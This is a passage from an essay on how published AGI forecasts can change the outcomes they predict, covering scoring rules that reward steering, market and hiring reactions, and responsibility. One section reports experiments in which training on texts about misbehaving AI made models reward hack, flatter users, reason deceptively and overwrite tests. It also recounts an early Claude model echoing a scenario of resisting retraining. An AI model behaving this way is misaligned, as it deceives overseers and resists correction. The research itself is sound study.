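Economists also found limits to the 1954 result. Jordan (1980) argued in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) still maintained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that most self-defeating public predictions have, in principle, at least one correct alternative.

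Morgenstern had other objections that a fixed point doesn't resolve. According to a blog post on his work, *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), he thought economists' samples were too small and too varied to support statistical predictions. This objection applies fully to forecasts of AGI's arrival, since there are no past arrivals to learn from.

### Several correct forecasts, or none

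Suppose investors will pay for an enormous data centre if and only if the published chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is at least 50%. The actual chance is 10% without the data centre and 90% with it. A published forecast of either 10% or 90% would then be correct.

She can't choose between the two figures on accuracy, and her choice affects whether AGI arrives. Whichever she publishes, she can later cite the result as evidence of her skill, as the person who spread the rumour could in Merton's bank run. She can instead publish both figures with their conditions, a 10% chance if investors stay away and a 90% chance if they invest. This is more informative than either number alone, and it leaves the decision to the investors.

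A smoother reaction can also have several fixed points, which are forecasts that match the probability they produce. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. With the paper's reaction curve, 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, but 60% is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 65%, the chance of a run becomes about 66%, and if it keeps updating its forecast to match, the forecast climbs towards 90%. With the same updating, a forecast that starts at 55% falls towards 10%.

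In the reverse of the data-centre example, governments halt AI development if the published chance is at least 50% and otherwise do nothing. Then *q* = 0.9 if *f* is below 0.5, and *q* = 0.1 otherwise. No forecast is correct, because every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high. The reaction curve jumps across the diagonal without touching it.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster facing such a jump can restore accuracy on average by choosing her forecast at random. Here she could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 49% or 51%. The chance of AGI would be 90% if she published 49% and 10% if she published 51%, so both her forecast and the chance of AGI would average 50%. But AGI arrives only once, and whichever figure she published would be wrong by 41 percentage points.

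Real governments seldom act on an exact percentage. If nobody knows the threshold, the chance that they intervene rises gradually with the forecast, and a self-consistent forecast becomes possible again. The risk that no such forecast exists therefore arises mainly when an official rule ties an action to a published number.

### How scoring can reward manipulation

Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may have a reason to publish a different one. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honesty as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows how the reward changes when it does. In one of Chan's models, the chance of the event drifts towards whatever the expert publishes. If *p* is the chance without any influence and the drift covers half the distance, then

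*q* = 0.5*f* + 0.5*p*

Suppose *p* is 0.3. The expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*², and lower is better. If the expert reports 0.3, the chance stays at 0.3 and her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she reports 0, the chance falls to 0.15 and her expected score is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0 = 0.15. She gets a better score by announcing that the event is impossible, even though she believes it would still have a 15% chance.

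The expected score is the sum of two parts, the unpredictability of the event, *q*(1 − *q*), and the square of the gap between the report and the resulting chance:

| Report | Resulting chance | Unpredictability | Squared gap | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.1600 | 0.0100 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.1275 | 0.0225 | 0.15 |

Reporting 0 lowers the expert's score slightly because it is inaccurate, but raises it more by making the event easier to predict. If *p* were 0.7, she would do best to report 1. A forecaster with this much influence who cares only about her score will exaggerate in whichever direction she already leans.

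The temptation to misreport shrinks quickly as the forecaster's influence does. If the chance moves only 5% of the way towards the forecast, the report with the best expected score is about 29% instead of 30%, and it improves her expected score by only about 0.0001. Only forecasters with the largest audiences therefore need to worry about the problem.

An expert who wants a good score will prefer a more predictable world, even if it is worse. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the extreme example that a dead person is much more predictable than a live one, in discussing powerful AI systems built to make predictions.

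An influential forecaster can still be honest. The expert in Chan's model cares only about her reward, but a real forecaster can report 30% because she believes it and accept the worse score. Readers who rank forecasters by their Brier scores would then put her below a rival who manipulated the outcome, so a good record is weaker evidence of honesty when the forecaster could influence the events she predicted.

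### Changing the score

Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule could remove the temptation. They considered all strictly proper rules. Under these rules, if forecasts don't affect the outcome, only the forecaster's true belief earns the best expected score. For every such rule, they found ways the world could react to forecasts that would make some other report score better than the self-consistent one. Under fairly mild assumptions about these reactions, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent.

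They also simulated 948 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes, using a version of the Brier score. On average, the best-scoring report was a distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities, about the distance between two forecasts that differ by 7 percentage points on each of two outcomes. Because the simulated worlds were simple and invented, this result shows that the error can be substantial, but not how large it is in practice.

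Oesterheld and colleagues found a remedy for yes-or-no questions. If the organiser knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome, they can design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to the probability it produces. But the reward for accuracy then has to vary enormously with the probability. An expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and only a few cents when it is near one-half. They proved that every such rule has this defect, and that no rule can achieve the same aim with three or more outcomes.

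A full AI timeline has far more than three outcomes, because each possible arrival year is a separate outcome. An organiser could use the remedy only by asking a single question, such as whether AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and would still have to guess how much influence the forecaster has.

Another approach is to divide the influence among many people. In a prediction market, traders bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues showed in a model that the price settles close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little influence, because traders who can't move the outcome do best by predicting it. Metaculus plausibly has a similar advantage because it draws on many volunteers, but a famous individual forecaster doesn't. If the event has several self-consistent forecasts, even a market of small traders may settle on a bad one.

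Chan suggests paying experts a flat fee and penalising them if an audit finds that they misreported. The flat fee removes the reward for manipulating the outcome, and the penalty gives experts a reason to be truthful. But Chan assumes auditors are more likely to catch a false report the further it is from the truth, which requires them to know something about the truth. Auditors of an AI timeline could at best compare the published date with the forecaster's models, notes and private remarks. Chan also concedes that manipulation is hard to define if every possible forecast would change the outcome.

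### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

These results depend on what counts as a good forecast. In a 2020 paper, Hardt, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic distinguished two standards. A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes the first forecast produced. It is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the outcomes it would itself produce.

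In Chan's example, 30% is the stable forecast. If the expert publishes it, the event has a 30% chance of happening, and no other forecast would have a better expected score given that chance. The optimal forecast is 0%, because publishing it makes the event easier to predict. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent, meaning that the event has the forecast probability once the forecast is published.

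Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say a forecaster can get a good score by learning, which means finding out more about the world as it is, or by steering, which means moving the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. They also compare stable forecasts to echo chambers. The forecaster sees nothing that contradicts her forecast, but she never sees what would have happened if she had published a different one.

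Perdomo (2025) found that a forecaster who can randomise her forecasts can always learn to make calibrated ones, however people react. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The forecaster's error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so the method suits a school that makes predictions about thousands of pupils but can't help someone forecasting a single event such as the arrival of AGI.

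Calibrated forecasts can be useless. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, and her calibration becomes nearly perfect as the difference between the two figures shrinks. But her forecasts are nearly identical, so they explain none of the variation in whether the event happens. Her expected Brier score is about 0.25, no better than if she had known nothing.

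If she always published 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time and her expected score would be 0.01. She would do equally well by always publishing 100%, but then the event would nearly always happen. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. That may be right for a school, which makes predictions to help its pupils, but it is much harder to accept from someone forecasting AGI, because her score is the same whichever outcome she steers toward and the public has given her no mandate to choose.

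A forecast's accuracy can also hide the harm it does. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that tries to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy by treating only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours go without, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. They die sooner than they would have with treatment, so the model becomes even better at separating patients who live longer from those who die sooner.

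Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved, in a simple setting, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it hasn't changed what happens to patients. Likewise, a warning meant to prevent a disaster will probably be less accurate if people heed it.

### Forecasting what follows from each decision

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by giving a separate forecast for each possible decision. In the simplified epidemic that Boeken and colleagues describe, officials' reactions made any single forecast wrong, but the forecaster can predict few infections with social distancing and many without it. Both predictions remain correct whatever the officials decide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly projects temperatures under several pollution scenarios.

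Conditional forecasts work only if the forecast affects the outcome through the decision alone. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 90% chance of many infections without a distancing order. If the figure frightens people into staying at home anyway, the chance without an order may fall to 40%, so publishing the forecast has made it inaccurate. She could also condition on how cautious people choose to be, but with two levels of caution she would have to make four forecasts instead of two.

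A conditional forecast can also go wrong if something else influences both the decision and the outcome. If officials impose distancing only where the virus is already spreading fast, places with distancing may have more infections than places without it. A forecaster who extrapolated from those places' records would wrongly conclude that distancing spreads disease.

Scoring creates a further problem, because nobody can check a forecast about a policy that wasn't chosen. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a government wants to choose whichever of two safety policies is more likely to succeed. Policy A has a 50% chance and policy B a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the government chooses A and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she reports B accurately but claims that A has only a 20% chance, the government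 chooses B and her expected score improves to about 0.19. The government never tries A, so it won't find out that she lied.

Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent such misreporting in general. One of their remedies is to pay the forecaster mainly according to how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. That requires everyone to agree on what a good result is, and disagreement about this is part of why AI policy is contentious. Their other remedy removes the advantage of an easy question by estimating how unpredictable the event was. It requires at least two similar cases for each decision, but there will be only one case of AGI.

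Hudson proposes making forecasters compete by giving each one her own accuracy score minus the average score of her rivals. If she steers the government towards a policy whose results are easier to predict, her rivals' scores rise as much as hers and she gains nothing. If a rival misreports the likely results of a policy that the government then adopts, she gains by reporting them correctly. Hudson proves that with two or more competitors the government can identify and choose the policy it prefers. The method also worked in experiments in a toy environment.

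However, the main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. People who forecast AGI disagree about those probabilities, and their reputations depend on much besides their scores. A more modest practical lesson is that several forecasters should publish estimates for the same set of policies, so that a false estimate for one policy stands out before the government chooses.

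### What a timeline should state

"A 44% chance of AGI by the end of 2030" is ambiguous if the forecaster is influential. It could mean the chance if everyone ignored the forecast, or the chance after people have read it and reacted. Either can be honest, but an investor or legislator needs to know which one she means. She should therefore state what reaction she has assumed, even if she expects the forecast to change very little.

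She can also forecast under several policies and show how likely she thinks each one is. Here is an invented example:

| Course of events | Chance of AGI by end of 2030 on this course | Chance of this course if people ignore the forecast | Chance of this course if people believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment and rules continue as now | 45% | 60% | 50% |
| Governments fund a race | 60% | 25% | 35% |
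| A treaty limits computing power | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| **Overall chance of AGI by end of 2030** | – | **44%** | **46%** |

To get the overall chance of AGI, she multiplies the chance of each course by the chance of AGI on that course, then adds the results. If people ignore her forecast, the total is 0.60 × 45% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.15 × 15%, or about 44%. If they believe it, a race becomes more likely, but in this example that raises the total by only about 2 points. Her self-consistent forecast is therefore 46%, provided people would react to 46% as they would to 44%.

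She may be quite wrong about the reaction. If the forecast instead doubled the chance of a treaty to 30%, and the first course became less likely by the same amount, the overall chance would be about 40%. Readers who disagree with her about politics can substitute their own probabilities for the courses and still use her estimates of how fast AI would progress on each, which they couldn't do if she gave only a single date.

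Her forecast can still make these estimates wrong unless she defines the courses fully. If "as now" describes the law but not the amount of investment, her forecast could attract enough money to make the 45% in the first row too low, even if policy didn't change. She should specify a range for investment as well as the rules. The head of an AI company should also include his own company's plans, since he partly controls which course it takes.

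## Whether AI forecasts have moved investment, jobs and policy

A forecaster who wants to account for how her readers will react needs to know how strongly people have reacted to past AI forecasts. The evidence is patchy, partly because it is easy to assume that a forecast caused the changes that followed it.

Evidence that a forecast had an effect should pass four tests. The change must come after the forecast, and soon enough to be a reaction to it. Someone who read or heard the forecast should have acted on it, preferably leaving a record of their reasons. The size of the effect should be plausible, since a blog post can move a share price for a day more easily than it can persuade investors to finance a data centre. Finally, no other explanation should fit better. With AI, the usual rival explanation is progress in the technology itself, which can impress both investors and forecasters.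 Outside the laboratory, no case so far passes all four tests comfortably.

### Warnings that attracted builders

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had spent most of the previous two decades warning that AI could kill everyone. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

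The claim about DeepMind is at least partly right. Its founders met the investor Peter Thiel through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised, and Thiel became one of their first backers. A start-up needs only a few million dollars at first, so a single early investor can matter. But the founders already meant to build AGI, so Yudkowsky's circle helped more by introducing them to Thiel than by motivating them.

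OpenAI is a better example, because a record of Altman's reasoning survives. In early 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That May he told Elon Musk, who had praised the same book, in an email that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. Kokotajlo's bus analogy leaves out people who believe the warning and conclude that they should build the technology themselves.

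Altman's "more than anyone else" is still hard to believe. He may have been teasing a critic who wanted companies like his shut down. Neural networks had been winning image-recognition contests since 2012, and Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, so somebody would probably have founded a rival without Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also mostly warned of danger and avoided giving dates, so his case shows that a warning can attract builders but is little evidence about the effect of timelines.

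Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a date in his 2024 forecast, *Situational Awareness*. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025. Its backers presumably knew his argument, so the forecast very probably helped him raise money. It is less clear that the money sped up AI, because a fund that buys shares from other investors gives the companies nothing directly, and the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year themselves.

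### The Citrini scenario

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes it as a fictional memo from June 2028, when AI agents have replaced so many office workers that American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%. In the memo, companies use the money they save on wages to buy more AI, which leads to more layoffs, and people who have lost well-paid jobs stop paying their mortgages. Citrini said the essay was a scenario, not a prediction.

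American shares fell the next day, with the Dow Jones index losing 1.7%, the S&P 500 1% and the Nasdaq 1.1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Some companies that Citrini had named fell much further. Vlastelica and Ford report in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* that the delivery company DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone each fell at least 6%, while Uber, Mastercard and Visa fell at least 4%.

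This pattern is the best evidence that the essay mattered. People had shared the essay over the weekend, when American exchanges were closed, and general gloom about the economy would hardly have affected DoorDash in particular. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang read it and replied to Citrini that "the ground is shifting underneath our feet". The portfolio manager Thomas George said the essay would leave anyone holding these shares with less conviction, though neither man said he had sold any.

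But other news may also have moved stocks that Monday. IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, after Anthropic announced that its programming tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM's computers. Anthropic's announcement explains that fall better than Citrini's essay does, and it helps explain why the Dow fell further than the other indexes, since IBM is one of its 30 companies. Nassim Taleb, author of *The Black Swan*, also warned that day of bankruptcies among software companies. The Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's tariffs the Friday before, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) mentioned tariffs alongside the essay.

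Investors were already nervous. American software shares had lost more than 20% since the start of the year, according to Westbrook's *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026). Earlier in February, the AI executive Matt Shumer had compared the moment to the weeks before the pandemic, in an essay that Fortune (2026) said had 85 million views. The Bank for International Settlements' *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026) describes investors moving out of large American companies in late 2025, before either essay. Some of those who sold on 23 February might have sold in March anyway.

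The exploratory study *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looked at share prices around several pieces of AI news that winter. Around 24 February, shares fell most at companies that would lose the most revenue from faster modernisation. Investors therefore seem to have distinguished between businesses, but either Citrini's essay or Anthropic's announcement could have led them to do so. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", which seems about right.

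Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, apparently accepted that the firm's essay had helped move the market. gmt8press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026) quotes him as saying that he would never have released the essay free had he known it could move the market. He has an interest in saying this, because a research firm gains from seeming influential.

A one-day drop in share prices is far short of a depression in 2028. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. He also argued that replacing most office workers would take vastly more computing power, and that companies would keep their staff wherever computing cost more than employees. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* found that analysts had raised their short-term earnings forecasts for American software companies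 throughout February, even as the shares fell. If investors moved money from software companies to the companies building AI, the essay could have hastened the technology it warned about, but nobody has shown that investors did this.

### Bond yields around new models

Researchers can't separate a forecast's effect from that of the day's other news by looking at a single Monday, but across many announcements the other news should tend to average out. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose government bonds because the payments don't depend on AI companies' profits. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. If the yields on these bonds move, investors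 have probably changed their minds about something larger than one industry.

Long-term bond yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some bonds, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the change in yields around each set. Hardly any of the random sets showed as extreme a change in ten-year yields as the releases did, using a window of 15 trading days either side of each date.

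They had tested many bonds, though, and some were bound to look unusual by chance. After they corrected for this, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect was 3.9% for the 15-day window and 13.2% for the 30-day window. A second method, which doesn't assume that companies choose release dates at random, gave 8% and 15%. Researchers usually want less than 5%, so only one of the four results passes. More than half the releases were in 2025, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one release from that of the next.

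Andrews and Farboodi also found that Metaculus's median date for AGI moved closer around the time of 17 model releases and further away around the time of 13. Bond yields fell mainly around the releases where the date moved closer. The more likely explanation is that the new models changed the minds of both forecasters and bond investors, although the dates and yields alone could suggest that forecasters were moving the bond market.

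The fall in yields is also puzzling. In standard theory, yields should rise whether people expect AI to make them rich or to kill them, because both expectations give them less reason to save. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average AI release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Other economists think yields could fall because AI may enrich households that save a lot, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields instead rose after companies released models that anyone can download. Unless economists can agree on which way a belief in early AGI should push interest rates, they can't use those rates to measure a forecast's effect.

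To isolate the effect of forecasts, an economist would need famous forecasts that came out on days with little other news. *AI 2027* doesn't qualify, because it came out on 3 April 2025, when the S&P 500 fell by nearly 5% after Trump had announced sweeping tariffs the day before. Ben West had the impression that investors hadn't rushed in after METR's paper, but that covers the same turbulent weeks.

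### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Few AI forecasts are as easy to check, because he named an occupation, a date and what people should do.

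Some medical students did say that AI put them off radiology. Bo Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian students in a study published in 2019, and two-thirds agreed that AI would reduce the demand for radiologists. Of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, about one in six said that anxiety about AI ruled it out. Cherry Sit and colleagues published a survey of 484 British students in 2020, in which about half said that AI made them less likely to consider radiology. Neither survey shows how much of this was due to Hinton's remark rather than the general talk about AI at the time, and students may not act on what they tell a survey.

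Yet the number of trainees didn't collapse. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Vacancies were also at a record high, and the average radiologist earned $520,000. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, according to the *New York Times*.

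The surveys and the workforce figures are compatible. Suppose 1,500 students compete for 1,000 places, and one in six gives up because of a forecast. The remaining 1,250 can still fill every place, so the forecast changes who becomes a radiologist but not how many people do. The forecast would have reduced the workforce only if hospitals had also believed it and closed their training programmes. Most didn't, perhaps because they could see how many scans were waiting.

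Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. If everyone had followed his advice, hospitals would now have even fewer radiologists and a stronger reason to buy software that reads scans. That would have helped fulfil the forecast but harmed patients whose scans went unread in the meantime.

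### Cutting staff in advance

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He said he was speaking out so that governments and other companies would prepare.

ThinkAdvisor (2026), a publication for financial advisers, overstated Amodei's forecast when repeating it, turning his "could" into a certainty and applying it to half of all office jobs, not just entry-level ones. An employer who froze hiring after reading that would be reacting to a forecast Amodei never made. The same article mentions a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that AI could replace most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Because so many executives are making similar predictions, nobody can trace a particular layoff to any one prediction.

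Employers seem to act on what they expect of AI. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in January 2026 on a survey of 1,006 executives around the world. Of these, 39% said their organizations had made small or moderate workforce cuts in anticipation of AI, and 21% said they had made large ones. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

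Few other studies separate expected from demonstrated ability so clearly. But the survey doesn't show where the expectations came from. Executives may have believed Amodei, a salesman, a rival's press release or their own engineers. They may also prefer to say that they are preparing for AI than to admit that they hired too many people after the pandemic. Lichtenberg notes that many companies seem to think they overhired then.

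Official unemployment figures are inconclusive. MSCI cites Anthropic research from March 2026 that found no increase in unemployment since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. People in those occupations were using AI to automate only about a third of the tasks it could feasibly do. But unemployment figures can miss graduates who can't find work in their field and instead stay at university or take other jobs.

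Cutting junior jobs prematurely can also partly fulfil the forecast. One company that dismisses its junior staff can hire them back if AI performs worse than expected, but if a whole industry stops training juniors for five years, it will run short of experienced people and may have to rely on AI even where the AI is worse.

### Vance's reading of *AI 2027*

Vice President Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. He told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

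Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said part of the difficulty was the arms race, because if America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

*AI 2027* had a known reader near the top of the American government, as few other forecasts have. But there is no sign that he acted on it, and he already held his view of the race before it appeared. In a speech in Paris two months earlier, in February 2025, he said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". His "I don't know" could be a small step back from that, but it is very weak evidence that the forecast influenced policy.

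The story also gives little support to Vance's worry. In the ending where the American company slows down, China keeps going, but America still comes out ahead because its AI is under control and China's isn't. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant to show that losing control of AI is the greater danger, but some readers came away thinking mainly about China. Ngo worried that the team's later plan could have the same effect.

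### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it discourages cooperation and encourages governments to neglect safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's abilities. A credible forecast that two countries are nearly tied would give them that kind of information. Both papers show how a forecast could start or worsen a race, but neither measured whether one has.

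The Cold War "missile gap" is a better test of whether forecasts change events. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the gap. By September 1961 satellite photographs had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built up its own arsenal. The timing is consistent with the forecast having driven the build-up, and Kennedy certainly acted on it. However, most of the missiles were installed after he knew the forecast was wrong, so the air force's demands and domestic politics must explain a good deal of the build-up. Politicians who commit to a race because of a forecast may also be unable to withdraw once it is corrected.

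The nearest equivalent in AI is Aschenbrenner's call for a government AGI project, which he compared to the wartime Manhattan Project. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The timing and the shared comparison are consistent with his having influenced the commission, but the comparison was an obvious one for people who wanted such a programme, and no commissioner is on record as having taken it from him. The recommendation also did not itself establish a programme.

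Amodei's September 2026 warning is more closely linked to an official decision, since the White House accord that followed recommended steps similar to the outside evaluation he had proposed. But the attack on Hugging Face gave officials a reason to act even without his forecast, and they adopted only the mildest part of his proposal. If they had expected a swarm to seize the internet within 6 to 12 months, they would presumably have done more. Amodei may have influenced which remedy they chose, but there is little sign that his predicted timeline affected their decision.

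### AI systems that read about themselves

Researchers can properly test only one effect of forecasts, their effect on AI systems, because they can train two copies of a model on different text and compare them. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed the basic mechanism, which is that a model can learn how to behave from a description. They trained a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, which answers in German. When they later asked the model to respond as Pangolin, it could answer in German without having seen any examples of Pangolin's conversations.

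In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on descriptions of misbehaviour makes it misbehave. Reward hacking means getting a good grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by rewriting the test that checks one's code. They generated two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it, one claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often did it and the other that Claude never did. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally overwrote the tests. The kind of further training companies do before releasing a model removed the worst of this behaviour, though subtler effects could remain.

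In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. Adding documents about misbehaving AI to the training data made the models noticeably more likely to choose harmful actions in test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

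These experiments pass every test, since the researchers controlled the timing and ruled out rival causes. They don't establish how large an effect a real forecast has, because the researchers used large numbers of documents written for the purpose. If *AI 2027* and all the writing about it came to 30 million words, they would make up 3 words in every million of a 10-trillion-word training set, which would also contain decades of science fiction about murderous robots. Removing a single forecast would probably change very little.

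However, published text can influence how a commercial model behaves. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes repeated details from a fictional scenario in which Claude resists being retrained. The company traced this to transcripts its researchers had published, and then trained the model to stop. The transcripts came from a safety experiment, not a forecast, but they vividly described, as a forecast might, how an AI could deceive its makers.

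Kokotajlo doesn't think this is a reason to keep quiet. On jasmi.news he said that if a company's AI would take over only because it had read stories about takeovers, the company is building it the wrong way, and something else would probably go wrong even without the stories. He compared such an AI to a moon rocket with raccoons living in its machinery, which astronauts shouldn't board even after engineers remove the raccoons.

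He is right that nobody should trust such an AI. But he also expects racing companies to launch systems they don't understand, and if they do, the number of frightening scenarios in the training data matters. Companies can leave those scenarios out, as he suggests, or add many more accounts of AI behaving well, which worked in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Either remedy takes little effort, and neither requires anyone to stop publishing forecasts.

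The cases compare as follows:

| Case | Claimed effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's warnings | Drew founders and early money into AGI | Moderate for OpenAI's founding; weak for "more than anyone else" |
| *Situational Awareness* | Raised money for AI investment | Strong for Aschenbrenner's own fund; weak for faster AI progress |
| Citrini's scenario | Share falls on 23 February 2026 | Moderate for companies it named; weak for the whole market |
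| AI model releases | Lower bond yields | Moderate for releases; none for forecasts |
| Hinton on radiologists | Fewer people enter radiology | Moderate that AI talk deterred some students; strong evidence against a shrinking workforce |
| Amodei and others on office jobs | Employers cut staff early | Moderate that employers acted on expectations; weak for any one forecast |
| *AI 2027* and Vance | Changed American policy | Strong that he read it; none that it changed policy |
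| Talk of an AI race | Helps to start the race | A plausible argument and a Cold War precedent; weak for AI so far |
| Amodei's 2026 warning | Led to the White House accord | Weak, because the Hugging Face attack is a good rival explanation |
| Text about misbehaving AI | Makes models misbehave | Strong in experiments; weak for any published forecast |

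## Who answers for what others do with a forecast

Even if investors had clearly poured money into AI because of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors wouldn't necessarily have to answer for it, because the investors are adults who chose what to do with their money. Answering for an effect means explaining it, correcting whatever misled people, and accepting blame for any carelessness. It seldom means a criminal trial, although an Italian court once sentenced seven people to prison for what they told or failed to tell the public about the risk of an earthquake.

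### Other people's free choices

The usual argument against holding the forecaster responsible comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They held that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of responsibility for the harm that follows. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, describes how the House of Lords relied on this principle in the case of Kennedy, who had supplied heroin to a man who then injected himself and died. The Lords treated the user as an adult able to make his own decisions, and held that Kennedy had not caused his death. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who predicts the date of an event hardly seems responsible for an investment that someone else makes because of the forecast.

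Many people share this intuition. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers found good support in psychology experiments for the importance that Hart and Honoré gave to choice.

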